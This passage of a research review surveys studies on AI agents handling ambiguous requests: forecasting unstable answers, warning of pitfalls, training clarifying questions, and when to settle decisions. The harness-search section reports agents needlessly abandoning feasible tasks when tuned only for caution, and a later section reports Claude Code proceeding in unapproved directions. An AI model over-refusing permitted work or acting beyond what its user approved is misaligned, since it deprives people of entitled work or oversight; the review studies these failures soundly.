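The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computing power. But its lead came mainly from the logic puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the Wikipedia claims.

A second forecaster predicted how much the answer depended on each part of the problem. Its labels came from removing one part at a time and rerunning OLMo. It scored 0.73, against 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.67 for GPT-5.4. A tool like this could show the manager that the sales total depends heavily on one sentence of the request, but it could not flag a missing rule about refunds, because it only scores text in the request.

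### Why a separate forecaster can beat introspection

OLMo itself scored at most 0.16 when it read its runs and predicted their repeatability. The finished run evidently contains useful information that OLMo's predictions didn't capture.

One likely reason is that the forecaster's training included thousands of examples of how often answers repeat, while ordinary training does little to teach a model this about itself. The forecaster can also learn which patterns in OLMo's reasoning tend to accompany unstable answers, even if the reasoning contains no words of doubt.

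Training a separate forecaster also leaves the original model unchanged, which avoids the problem Blandfort and Pawar encountered when they trained models to predict themselves.

The forecaster's success doesn't depend much on special access to OLMo. A version with the same design but random starting weights, which had none of OLMo's knowledge, still scored 0.48. Starting from OLMo's weights raised the score to 0.57. Levy and colleagues did not try starting from a different trained model, so the improvement may come from general knowledge of language rather than anything specific to OLMo.

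The skill also transfers poorly to new kinds of problem. Forecasters trained on two kinds of problem and tested on the third scored 0.24 on the Wikipedia claims, 0.12 on the word problems and 0.005 on the logic puzzles. Further training on the third kind raised these scores to 0.54, 0.19 and 0.44. A company would probably need many recorded runs of similar reports before a forecaster became useful. It would also have to define when two reports agree, which is harder than comparing two short answers.

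### Warning an agent where its course leads

A forecaster can also predict how the environment will respond to an agent. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to review each action Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposes before Claude takes it. The forecaster either lets the action pass or describes what is likely to go wrong over the next several steps, and Claude then keeps or changes the action.

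One task in a simulated science laboratory is to melt or boil tin. The laboratory may contain a tin cup, and an agent that selects the cup as its target fails, because the task is about the substance, not a container made of it. The agent can't undo the selection, so a warning helps only if it comes before the agent selects a target.

To make the training data, the researchers had Claude attempt each training task three times. A language model then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, found the step where the failed attempt went wrong, and wrote a warning based on what the agent could have known at that point. In a second stage, the forecaster received a reward when the agent it advised succeeded.

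With the forecaster's help, Claude's success rate rose from 54.6% to 78.9% in the laboratory and from 72.7% to 80.4% on a set of web tasks. The forecaster also helped four other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, so it had learned mostly about the environment rather than the habits of one agent.

Most steps need no warning, and a forecaster trained on the natural mix of steps warned at only 3% of steps in the laboratory. When the training data had equal numbers of steps with and without warnings, it warned at 26%, and the agent's success rate rose from 67% to 72%. A model trained to list ambiguities before a task could likewise learn to list none if most of its training examples contained none.

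The researchers also varied how far ahead an earlier forecaster looked. Predicting events up to the next milestone worked slightly better than predicting the whole remaining task. On the web tasks, the agent scored 71% with whole-task forecasts and 73% without any forecast, a small difference that could be due to chance.

These pitfalls are mistakes by a fixed standard, so an agent that is warned about them can avoid them without asking anyone. But if the agent is about to subtract refunds, a forecaster could predict how the total will change and still couldn't determine which total the manager wants.

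### Hard tasks and unlucky attempts

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes training an agent to state at every step its chance of success. The reward for each estimate is 1 minus its squared error (the Brier score), so the agent's average reward is highest when it states its true chance. If it succeeds on 20% of attempts, its average reward is 0.84 for always stating 20%, 0.75 for 50% and 0.48 for 80%.

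The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, completed about 20% of its tasks in a simulated household. Before training, its first estimates barely predicted whether it would succeed. When it always chose the most probable next word, it gave a 50% chance of success with its first action on all 64 tasks. When it sampled words at random, as is usual, its first estimates separated successes from failures with a score of 0.56, where guessing scores 0.5. Four versions of the training raised this to between 0.64 and 0.70. Training lowered the average estimate over the first three steps from 48% to between 10% and 19%, so the agent also learned that it usually fails.

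A good score here doesn't mean that the agent can tell which attempt will fail. Suppose it makes six attempts at each of two tasks, and succeeds five times on the easy one and once on the hard one. It states 83% for every attempt at the easy task and 17% for every attempt at the hard one. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a success with a failure:

- In 25 pairs, the success is on the easy task and the failure on the hard one, so the success has the higher estimate.
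- In 10 pairs, both attempts are at the same task and have the same estimate. Each of these ties counts as half.
- In one pair, the success is on the hard task and the failure on the easy one, so the estimates are the wrong way round.

The score is (25 + 5) ÷ 36, or 0.83, although the agent can't distinguish any attempt from another at the same task.

The real gains were mostly of this kind. Among attempts at the same task, training did not reliably improve the score over the first three steps, which was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it. In a text adventure game, training improved the early estimates in these comparisons, but the effect disappeared over the full run. The experiments could not establish whether the early improvement came from better judgement or from the agent stating its estimates more consistently in the required form.

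This limit is expected, because most of the random choices that make attempts differ haven't happened by the first action. A person preparing a task only needs to know whether it often goes wrong, and training does improve estimates of that. A manager can use these estimates to decide which of ten planned reports needs a closer look.

### Rewarding questions that a person can answer

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called Clariti to write questions about software problems before a programming agent starts work. Clariti receives only a problem report from which the researchers removed some information. A simulated user then answers its questions from the full report.

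Rewarding the agent for fixing the problem would require a complete repair attempt for each training example, which takes a lot of computation. The researchers first measured which kinds of information affected success. Across 700 reports, removing information lowered the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error details, such as crash messages, seemed to matter most, although the ranking was uncertain.

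They then built a reward from four parts:

- Novelty: the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer.
- Variety: the share that are neither repetitive nor generic enough to suit almost any report.
- Answerability: the share whose answers appear in the full report. "Share the error trace" usually passes, while a question about a program's internal order of operations usually fails.
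- Relevance: the average importance of the kinds of information requested.

The final reward is the average of the scores on the four parts. If a set of questions scores too low on one part, it gets no reward and the later parts aren't scored. This order prevents a model from scoring well on answerability by asking for facts that the report already states.

The table shows the results on 250 problems. The same agent, Seed OSS 36B, did the repairs every time.

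| Source of the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Clariti without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Clariti without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

Clariti led GPT-5 by three problems, so the two were about equally helpful, but Clariti asked 41% fewer questions. Training by imitation alone had reached only 24.2%, so nearly all the gain came from the reward.

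Only about 37% of the questions from either model were answerable by the paper's test. A real user might know more than the written report contains, but could still expect many questions they couldn't usefully answer. Clariti was also worse than GPT-5 at finding gaps that require a deep understanding of the code.

Many of Clariti's questions resemble those on a standard bug-report form. For a bug report about stray spaces in a document, it asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. The paper doesn't compare Clariti with a fixed form, which might do nearly as well. For sales reports, someone would have to measure again which missing details change the result. The important ones might be which table to use and how to treat refunds.

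### Rewarding questions during the work

Trinh and colleagues used a similar approach to train Qwen3 32B to ask questions as it worked. They gave it tasks with planted blockers and used a reward that stands in for Ask-F1, their combined measure of precision and recall. Each question that targets a blocker adds 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracts 0.1. At the end, the share of blockers the model found is also added.

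In a task with four blockers, finding a new one is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. If a question has probability *q* of finding one, its expected reward is:

0.55*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.65*q* − 0.1

This is positive whenever *q* is above about 15%, so the model gains by asking even when it expects most of its questions to miss. That threshold would suit a list of questions for the manager to skim, but an agent that stops work for each question might need a larger penalty.

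The researchers trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks in each field. Precision, recall and the share of tasks completed all improved. Each version also improved in the field it hadn't trained on, though by less.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to recognize uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. That may be partly right, but some of the transfer could come from learning how to phrase questions for the simulated colleague, which is the same in both fields and follows the same strict rules. The model was also able to explore the files before asking, so the experiment doesn't show that it learned to identify blockers in advance.

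### Changing the harness instead of the model

Developers can also change an agent's behaviour without training the model. Chen and colleagues kept GPT-5.5 fixed and searched for a better harness. In each of eight rounds, GPT-5.5 proposed three sets of changes to the harness's prompts, control flow or stopping rules, and the search kept the best harness found so far.

One search scored the agent only on blocked tasks, using the strict score that requires it to abandon the task for the right reason. Another search also gave credit for completing feasible tasks. The table shows each search's results on the tasks it used to choose the harness.

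| Tasks | What the search rewarded | Blocked tasks handled correctly | Feasible tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Blocked tasks only | 45.3% → 93.8% | Not scored |
| | Both | 53.1% → 76.6% | 55.8% → 72.1% |
| Shop | Blocked tasks only | 42.2% → 60.9% | Not scored |
| | Both | 40.6% → 51.6% | 40.6% → 62.5% |

The search chose the harness for its score on the same 64 tasks used to measure the rise to 93.8%. This risks overfitting, in which a system improves on the cases used to develop it without improving on new ones. Part of the rise could be luck, because the search picked the highest score. If 24 harnesses all had a true success rate of 45%, the best score on 64 tasks would be about 57%. Luck therefore can't explain most of the rise, but the winning harness may contain rules that suit only those tasks. Chen and colleagues did not test it on new blocked command-line tasks.

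They did test new tasks in the shop, where the rise was smaller and luck could account for more of it. The harness chosen only for blocked tasks handled 8 of 32 new blocked tasks correctly, no more than the original harness. It completed only 9 of 32 new feasible tasks, while the original completed 19. The harness chosen for both goals handled 10 blocked tasks and completed 19 feasible ones. Each result comes from one attempt per task, so the two extra blocked tasks are weak evidence of improvement.

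Rewarding caution alone is risky because a search that scores only blocked tasks doesn't penalize a harness that makes the agent give up on feasible ones. On 45 new feasible command-line tasks, the agent gave up needlessly 4.4% of the time with the harness chosen for blocked tasks alone, compared with 0.7% with the one chosen for both blocked and feasible tasks. It also completed fewer tasks, 55.6% against 63.7%, and needless refusals explain less than half of that difference. For the same reason, training a model to list ambiguities needs to include clear requests and penalize the model for inventing problems in them.

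Chen and colleagues also had to make sure they credited the agent only for its own actions. In one test, the harness wrote every notice abandoning a task, but a simple score would still have credited the agent on 53 of 64 blocked tasks.

### What training improves before the start

The pitfall warnings, the harness search and Trinh and colleagues' training all improve how an agent reacts after it has started a task. They could make a long task safer, but someone has to be available to answer the agent's questions.

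Levy and colleagues' forecaster normally needs a finished run, so it could help with the sales report after one trial. They also trained a version that saw only the problem. It scored 0.35 at predicting repeatability, compared with 0.57 for the version that saw the run. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.35 after reading the finished runs. Some of what makes an answer unstable can therefore be predicted in advance, at least for problems like those in the training data.

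Wang and colleagues also tested advice given before the start. They trained the same kind of model to write a short plan from the task description alone, using past successes as examples. With this advice, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 69.2% of the laboratory tasks and 74.3% of the web tasks. With warnings during the work from a model that had not yet had its second stage of training, it succeeded on 71.4% and 75.0%, which is hardly better. Giving the agent the record of the most similar task it had already solved worked about as well, at 70.2% and 73.3%. For a quarterly report, the simplest aid may therefore be the record of the last one, including the manager's answers.

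Clariti comes closest to producing an advance list, because it writes its questions before work begins and a person can answer them all at once. But it learned from gaps that researchers had made in problem reports, not from the choices that differ between an agent's runs. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on such choices. Doing so would require many past requests, each paired with the choices that differed across several runs of the same task, and this data would be expensive to collect.

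## Which decisions to settle beforehand and which to leave until later

The manager has to choose which questions on the agent's list to answer before the work starts. Models flag many points that the request already settles, so answering every question could take longer than correcting an occasional mistake. Other questions make sense only once the agent has seen the data, and some of them never come up.

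### When a question is worth the interruption

The value of information is how much the expected result improves when someone answers a question before acting. Gulati and colleagues trace the idea to Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966.

Suppose the manager needs five minutes to deal with a question about refunds, and a wrong assumption would cost an hour of rework. If the agent has a 30% chance of assuming the wrong thing, not asking costs 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so the question is worth its five minutes. If the chance is only 5%, not asking costs 3 minutes on average, and the agent should get on with the job. The two costs are equal at 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%. In general, a question is worth asking if:

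*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent would choose wrongly without asking, *L* is the loss from that mistake, and *c* is the loss from asking.

The chance *p* differs from the chance that the request is ambiguous. "Last quarter" has two readings, but if the company's fiscal year matches the calendar, both cover the same dates and *p* is zero. If the agent subtracts refunds in half its runs, *p* is 50% whichever treatment the manager wants. If it subtracts them in every run, *p* is the chance that the manager wants something else, which repeated runs can't measure.

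The time lost, *L*, depends on whether anyone notices the mistake. The estimate of one hour of rework assumes that the manager spots the wrong total. If the error gets into a budget unnoticed and later takes twenty hours to fix, even a 1% chance of that means an average loss of 12 minutes.

Asking several questions together lowers *c*. Suppose four of the five minutes are spent breaking off other work and one is spent answering. Five separate interruptions then take 25 minutes, while five questions asked together take nine. Each extra question adds one minute to the list, so the 5% risk is enough to justify adding a question, though it was too small to justify a separate interruption.

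The calculation also assumes that the manager can answer. In tests of Clariti, the model trained to ask about software problems, only about 37% of the questions were answerable. At that rate, a question worth 18 minutes if answered would be worth about 7 minutes on average.

### Testing which gaps matter

In practice nobody knows *p* or *L* exactly, but the trials by Pu and colleagues with shortened instructions give some idea of which gaps matter. They used three existing tests: MCP-Atlas, where agents use software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software repairs. A language model divided each task's instructions into small pieces of information of four kinds:

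- Goal: what the agent should produce, such as what kind of summary.
- Constraint: the rules, limits or methods to apply, such as whether "top customers" means by revenue or by number of orders.
- Input: which file, system or data to use.
- Context: background knowledge, such as which "team" should receive a report.

In the sales request, the choice of table is a missing input, and the dates and the treatment of refunds are missing constraints.

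The model also gave each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. One was for how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value, and the other for how easily the agent could guess or find the right one:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of a required output file scores 1, because an agent can't guess it and the task fails without it. An input file that the agent might find by looking in a folder scores 0.5. The manager could rank an advance list the same way.

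These scores are only a model's estimates, so the researchers tested the gaps by running agents on the shortened instructions. Of 233 shortened versions of the office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical (the agents always failed), 54 were divergent (the results varied) and 15 were benign (the agents reliably filled the gap). The other 18 had become different but complete tasks. For example, removing the ages from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", which is still a clear request.

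The outcome-critical count is probably too high. Even with full instructions, the models passed only 54% to 69% of these office tasks in three attempts, so the missing information did not cause all of the failures.

The final collection has 285 shortened tasks from the three tests, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Asking helped most with outcome-critical gaps. On the tool tasks, being able to question a simulated user raised Claude Opus 4.5's pass@3 from 14% to 70% on outcome-critical gaps, but only from 73% to 77% on divergent gaps and from 90% to 100% on benign ones. The outcome-critical half of the gaps therefore accounted for about 28 of the 31 points Opus gained overall.

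Gemini 3 Flash also did worse when a detail was vague than when it was missing. Its pass@3 on the office tasks was 19% when the researchers replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", and 30% when they deleted it. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents make confident wrong assumptions about vague references but notice omissions more easily. A manager who hasn't decided on a detail may do better to leave it out than to write a vague phrase that sounds like a decision.

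### How often agents ask and what they gain

The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question, and how many percentage points its pass@3 rose when it had a user to ask. The study has no software result for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Tools: asked | Gain | Office: asked | Gain | Software: asked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 31.0 | 48% | 7.1 | – | – |
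| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 32.0 | 79% | 5.9 | 11% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 32.0 | 87% | 6.5 | 81% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 26.0 | 18% | 4.8 | 12% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21.0 | 32% | 4.2 | 0% | −1.0 |

How much a model should ask seems to depend on the kind of task. On the tool tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points, though GPT-5.2 asked well over twice as many questions. On software tasks with outcome-critical gaps, GPT-5.2's questions helped: it passed none when it couldn't ask and 71% when it could. Sonnet's pass rate on those tasks rose only from 45% to 48% because it hardly ever asked.

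Sonnet's low ask rate did little harm on the other software tasks. It passed 79% of all the shortened tasks without help, probably because the code often contained what the instructions left out. The right ask rate can therefore depend on the kind of work.

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent would ask fewer questions if it thought the user's time was valuable. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tool tasks 300 times with each of several descriptions of the user. One described a user waiting beside the agent to answer questions. Another described a very busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The scores below measure partial progress, the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent reached.

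| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in score from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Asking more questions brought quickly diminishing returns. The 62 extra questions between the first row and the second added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. Sonnet was also fairly selective, asking 0.99 times per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, but 0.22 times when the gap was benign and the user was busy.

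A sentence about the manager's availability can change an agent's behaviour considerably, but the executive's description also told the agent to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. That instruction may have affected the agent more than the mention of a busy diary. The experiment used only one model.

Telling an agent to plan was less useful. On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 80% of runs when it had to write a plan first, compared with 73% for the ordinary agent. That difference is doubtful, because the study's main results give 87% for what appears to be the same ordinary agent.

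Planning also increased how often the agent asked much more when gaps were benign than when they were outcome-critical. With benign gaps, the planning agent asked in 88% of runs and the ordinary agent in 58%. With outcome-critical gaps, the figures were 77% and 74%. Overall, asking raised the planning agent's pass@3 by 6.0 points and the ordinary agent's by 6.5. Only 15 tasks had benign gaps, but the results give no sign that planning helps an agent pick out the questions that matter. A plan may be more useful for the manager to read than for getting the agent to ask questions.

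### What an answer is worth as the work goes on

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati and colleagues describe this with a simple bound:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

VOI(*t*) is the value of the answer at time *t*, and VOI(0) is its value at the start. *C*(*t*) is the agent's commitment, the share of its actions so far that depend on the missing information. The bound on VOI(*t*) assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. Suppose knowing which quarter the manager means would raise the chance of a correct report by 40 percentage points at the start. If 25% of the agent's actions already depend on its guess, the answer can now add at most 30 points.

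*C* makes more sense as the share of the work that the agent would have to throw away than as its literal definition. Reading a table commits the agent to very little, while sending the finished report to the board commits it completely. Under the literal definition, *C* would be close to 1 after the first step, because almost every action depends on the task's goal. An answer about the goal would then already be nearly worthless, which is not what the experiment showed. Gulati and colleagues did not measure *C*, so their results don't test the bound directly.

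They did measure how much late answers help. They ran 84 of the shortened tasks from LHAW three times per model under each of seven conditions, more than 6,000 runs in total. In one condition the agent had the full instructions, and in another it never got the missing information. In the other five, the software inserted the answer 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, as if the user had just remembered to mention it. The agents could not ask questions themselves.

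The table gives pass@3, averaged over tasks and models.

| Tasks | Missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| | Input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Software | Goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| | Input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
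| | Constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On the tool tasks, an answer about the goal helped nearly as much 10% of the way through the task as at the start, but by 30% about three-quarters of that benefit was gone. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action. This is good evidence for settling the goal before the agent does anything substantial.

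Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway through a task. The evidence from the tool tasks is thin. Pass@3 was 0.36 when the answer came at 50%, compared with 0.33 with no answer. The average covers only 28 combinations of task and model, so a single one could account for the gap. The software tasks support the conclusion better.

The software results contradict the researchers' further claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer at all. In those results, late answers beat no answer for all four kinds of information. For example, a constraint that arrived at 90% gave a pass@3 of 0.68, compared with 0.56 without it. On the tool tasks, late answers about the goal made almost no difference. The clearest drops were for inputs at 90% and for context at 70% (0.40, compared with 0.60 with no answer), but the context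 figures cover only five combinations of task and model.

A likely reason is that an agent can revise code. If it learns late that a function must reject negative numbers, it can add a line. An agent that has used the wrong tools for most of a short task can reuse less of its work. The sales report is more like the software, because the agent can correct a database query and run it again.

On the office tasks, pass@3 was at most 0.29 even with full instructions, so the timing of the answer had little room to make a difference. Later answers may have wasted more work, though. The share of actions that didn't appear in runs with full instructions rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through to 22% when it came at 90%. Some of those actions may still have taught the agent something useful, so 22% is an upper limit on the waste.

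In a separate experiment, agents could decide whether and when to ask questions. Three models each made 100 attempts at office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By those points in a run, an answer about the goal had lost most of its value on the tool tasks. An agent that chooses when to ask may therefore ask about the most important things too late, and requesting a list at the start would avoid the problem.

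These ask rates are much lower than the 87%, 79% and 32% that Pu and colleagues found for the same three models on the same office test. The two studies used different selections of tasks and different set-ups, so published ask rates are a poor guide to how often a model will ask in someone's own office.

### Asking first, asking during the work, or showing alternatives afterwards

The manager can settle a decision at three points, and each has its own costs.

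If the agent asks its questions before it starts, the manager answers them all in one sitting and the job then runs without waiting. But the manager has to answer without seeing the data, and may spend time on situations that never arise.

An agent that asks questions during the work can base them on what it has found, but it may have to wait for answers. If the manager is in a two-hour meeting, a five-minute question can hold up the job for two hours unless the agent has other work to do.

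The agent can also make an assumption, finish the job and show what the other options would have produced. Nobody has to wait, and the manager can compare real results. This takes more computation and only works if the agent can still change course. When many choices are open, there are too many combinations to show, so the agent would have to select a few.

For the sales report, a mixture works best.

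| Decision | When to settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar or fiscal quarter | Before the start | Every figure depends on it, and the manager already knows |
| Orders or invoices | After a read-only look at the data | The agent has to find both tables before it can ask |
| Whether to subtract refunds | Afterwards, from two totals | The agent can calculate both cheaply |
| Which exchange rate to use | Only if the agent uses the invoice table | The question may never arise |
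| Whether to send the report to the board | Just before sending | The agent can't take it back |

### Do people make better use of alternatives when they see them?

Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, studied showing alternatives afterwards. In their example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a class. The agent finds a correct price for state residents, the teacher checks it and the agent buys the tickets. At the door, the teacher has to pay extra because some of the children live in another state. Checking didn't help because nothing on the page was wrong. Showing both prices before the purchase would have revealed the assumption that all the children lived in the state.

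The researchers tested the idea on 48 people who knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. Each person considered two research questions, one about whether having children affects how often people have affairs and the other about which capuchin monkeys win fights. They saw a single analysis for one question and three or nine defensible analyses side by side for the other. They estimated the answer to each question before and after seeing the analyses.

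To measure how far a result swayed people, the researchers used the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone whose estimate moves from 0 to 6 after seeing a result of 10 has given that result a weight of 0.6. Seeing several analyses lowered the weight people gave to an extreme result by 0.28 on average. Their final estimates were also closer to the middle of the full set of results.

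People spent over two minutes longer on the display with several analyses and found it harder to take in, although two-thirds of them preferred it. The effects of showing nine analyses instead of three were too uncertain to tell which was better.

The single analysis always gave the highest or lowest answer of the nine, so the experiment shows how much alternatives help when the agent reaches an extreme answer. They would help less if its answer were typical. Human experts had also prepared the alternative analyses beforehand. An agent would have to think of them itself, and would have the same difficulty as it would in making a list in advance.

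People may miss an assumption if they have to think of the alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 people named a specific alternative, such as a different statistical model, and ten others said in general terms that they would change the variables or the model. The manager may be equally unlikely to think of refunds when looking at a finished sales report, so the agent should name the options whenever it raises a decision.

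### Making programmers decide first

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite arrangement, in which a programmer makes many decisions before the agent writes any code. Their tool, Aporia, reads the existing code and asks yes/no questions, five at a time, about the feature the programmer wants. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to relevant code. The answers go into a list that the programmer can edit, and Aporia turns each answer into tests for the finished program.

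One question about a system for managing conference submissions was whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. In the researchers' example, the question reminds the programmer that reviewers shouldn't see authors' names either, which a long written plan might not have done.

Fourteen programmers each spent 25 minutes on a task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Aporia, the programmers made about three times as many decisions. They also answered 13.5 times as many questions, mostly because of how Aporia works.

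More importantly, the programmers seemed to understand their programs better with Aporia. After each task, they described from memory how their program behaved, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code. With Aporia, 4.7% of the described rules were wrong, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. One programmer, for example, wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when those users could open the papers. The programmers reported about the same workload with both tools, so the extra decisions don't seem to have been a burden.

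The study did not measure whether the programs were better, and its tasks left many choices open. Several programmers said they would prefer an ordinary agent for small edits or when they already had clear goals.

It also showed some problems with deciding early. Four participants found some of the questions irrelevant, and one admitted to clicking "yes" without much thought. The same person added a rule to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, although the system had no data about either. Three people had trouble changing direction once they had started. The researchers call this premature commitment, which happens when a tool makes people decide in a fixed order. The sales manager should be able to leave an entry blank or mark it "show me both".

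### What developers tell their models to do

The companies that make the models also influence how often agents ask questions. Anthropic trains its general-access Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how they should behave. According to the document, Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request, without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". The document lists asking more questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks as a fault that makes Claude annoying and less useful. It also states that Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request.

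This rule resembles a value-of-information calculation, but it relies on the model to estimate how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be. Models tend to be overconfident about their work. An agent that estimates a 30% risk as 5% will skip a question that was worth asking, even if it follows the rule.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. As of February 2025, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, it included "state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline rather than a firm rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The summary of changes also refers to other small edits, but doesn't mention clarifying questions. Stating assumptions helps the manager even when the agent doesn't ask questions, because a report that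 begins "Refunds not subtracted" is much easier to correct.

A product's built-in instructions can make an agent even more likely to carry on without asking. Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, complains that Claude Code kept setting off in directions nobody had approved. When asked why, the agent quoted its system prompt (the standing instructions that the software supplies). According to the quoted passage, the user "is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task", and asking for permission would block the work. The agent's own account is the only evidence for this wording, and the prompt may differ between versions. But if the account is accurate, the effect is probably like that of the busy executive in the experiment by Pu and colleagues. A manager who is available to answer questions should tell the agent so.

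There is little public data on how often deployed agents ask questions. In Anthropic's sample of Claude Code turns, about half the times Claude stopped, it did so to offer a choice of approaches or ask for clarification. That figure covers only the times Claude stopped, so it doesn't measure how often Claude carried on when it should have asked. No other developer seems to have released comparable figures.
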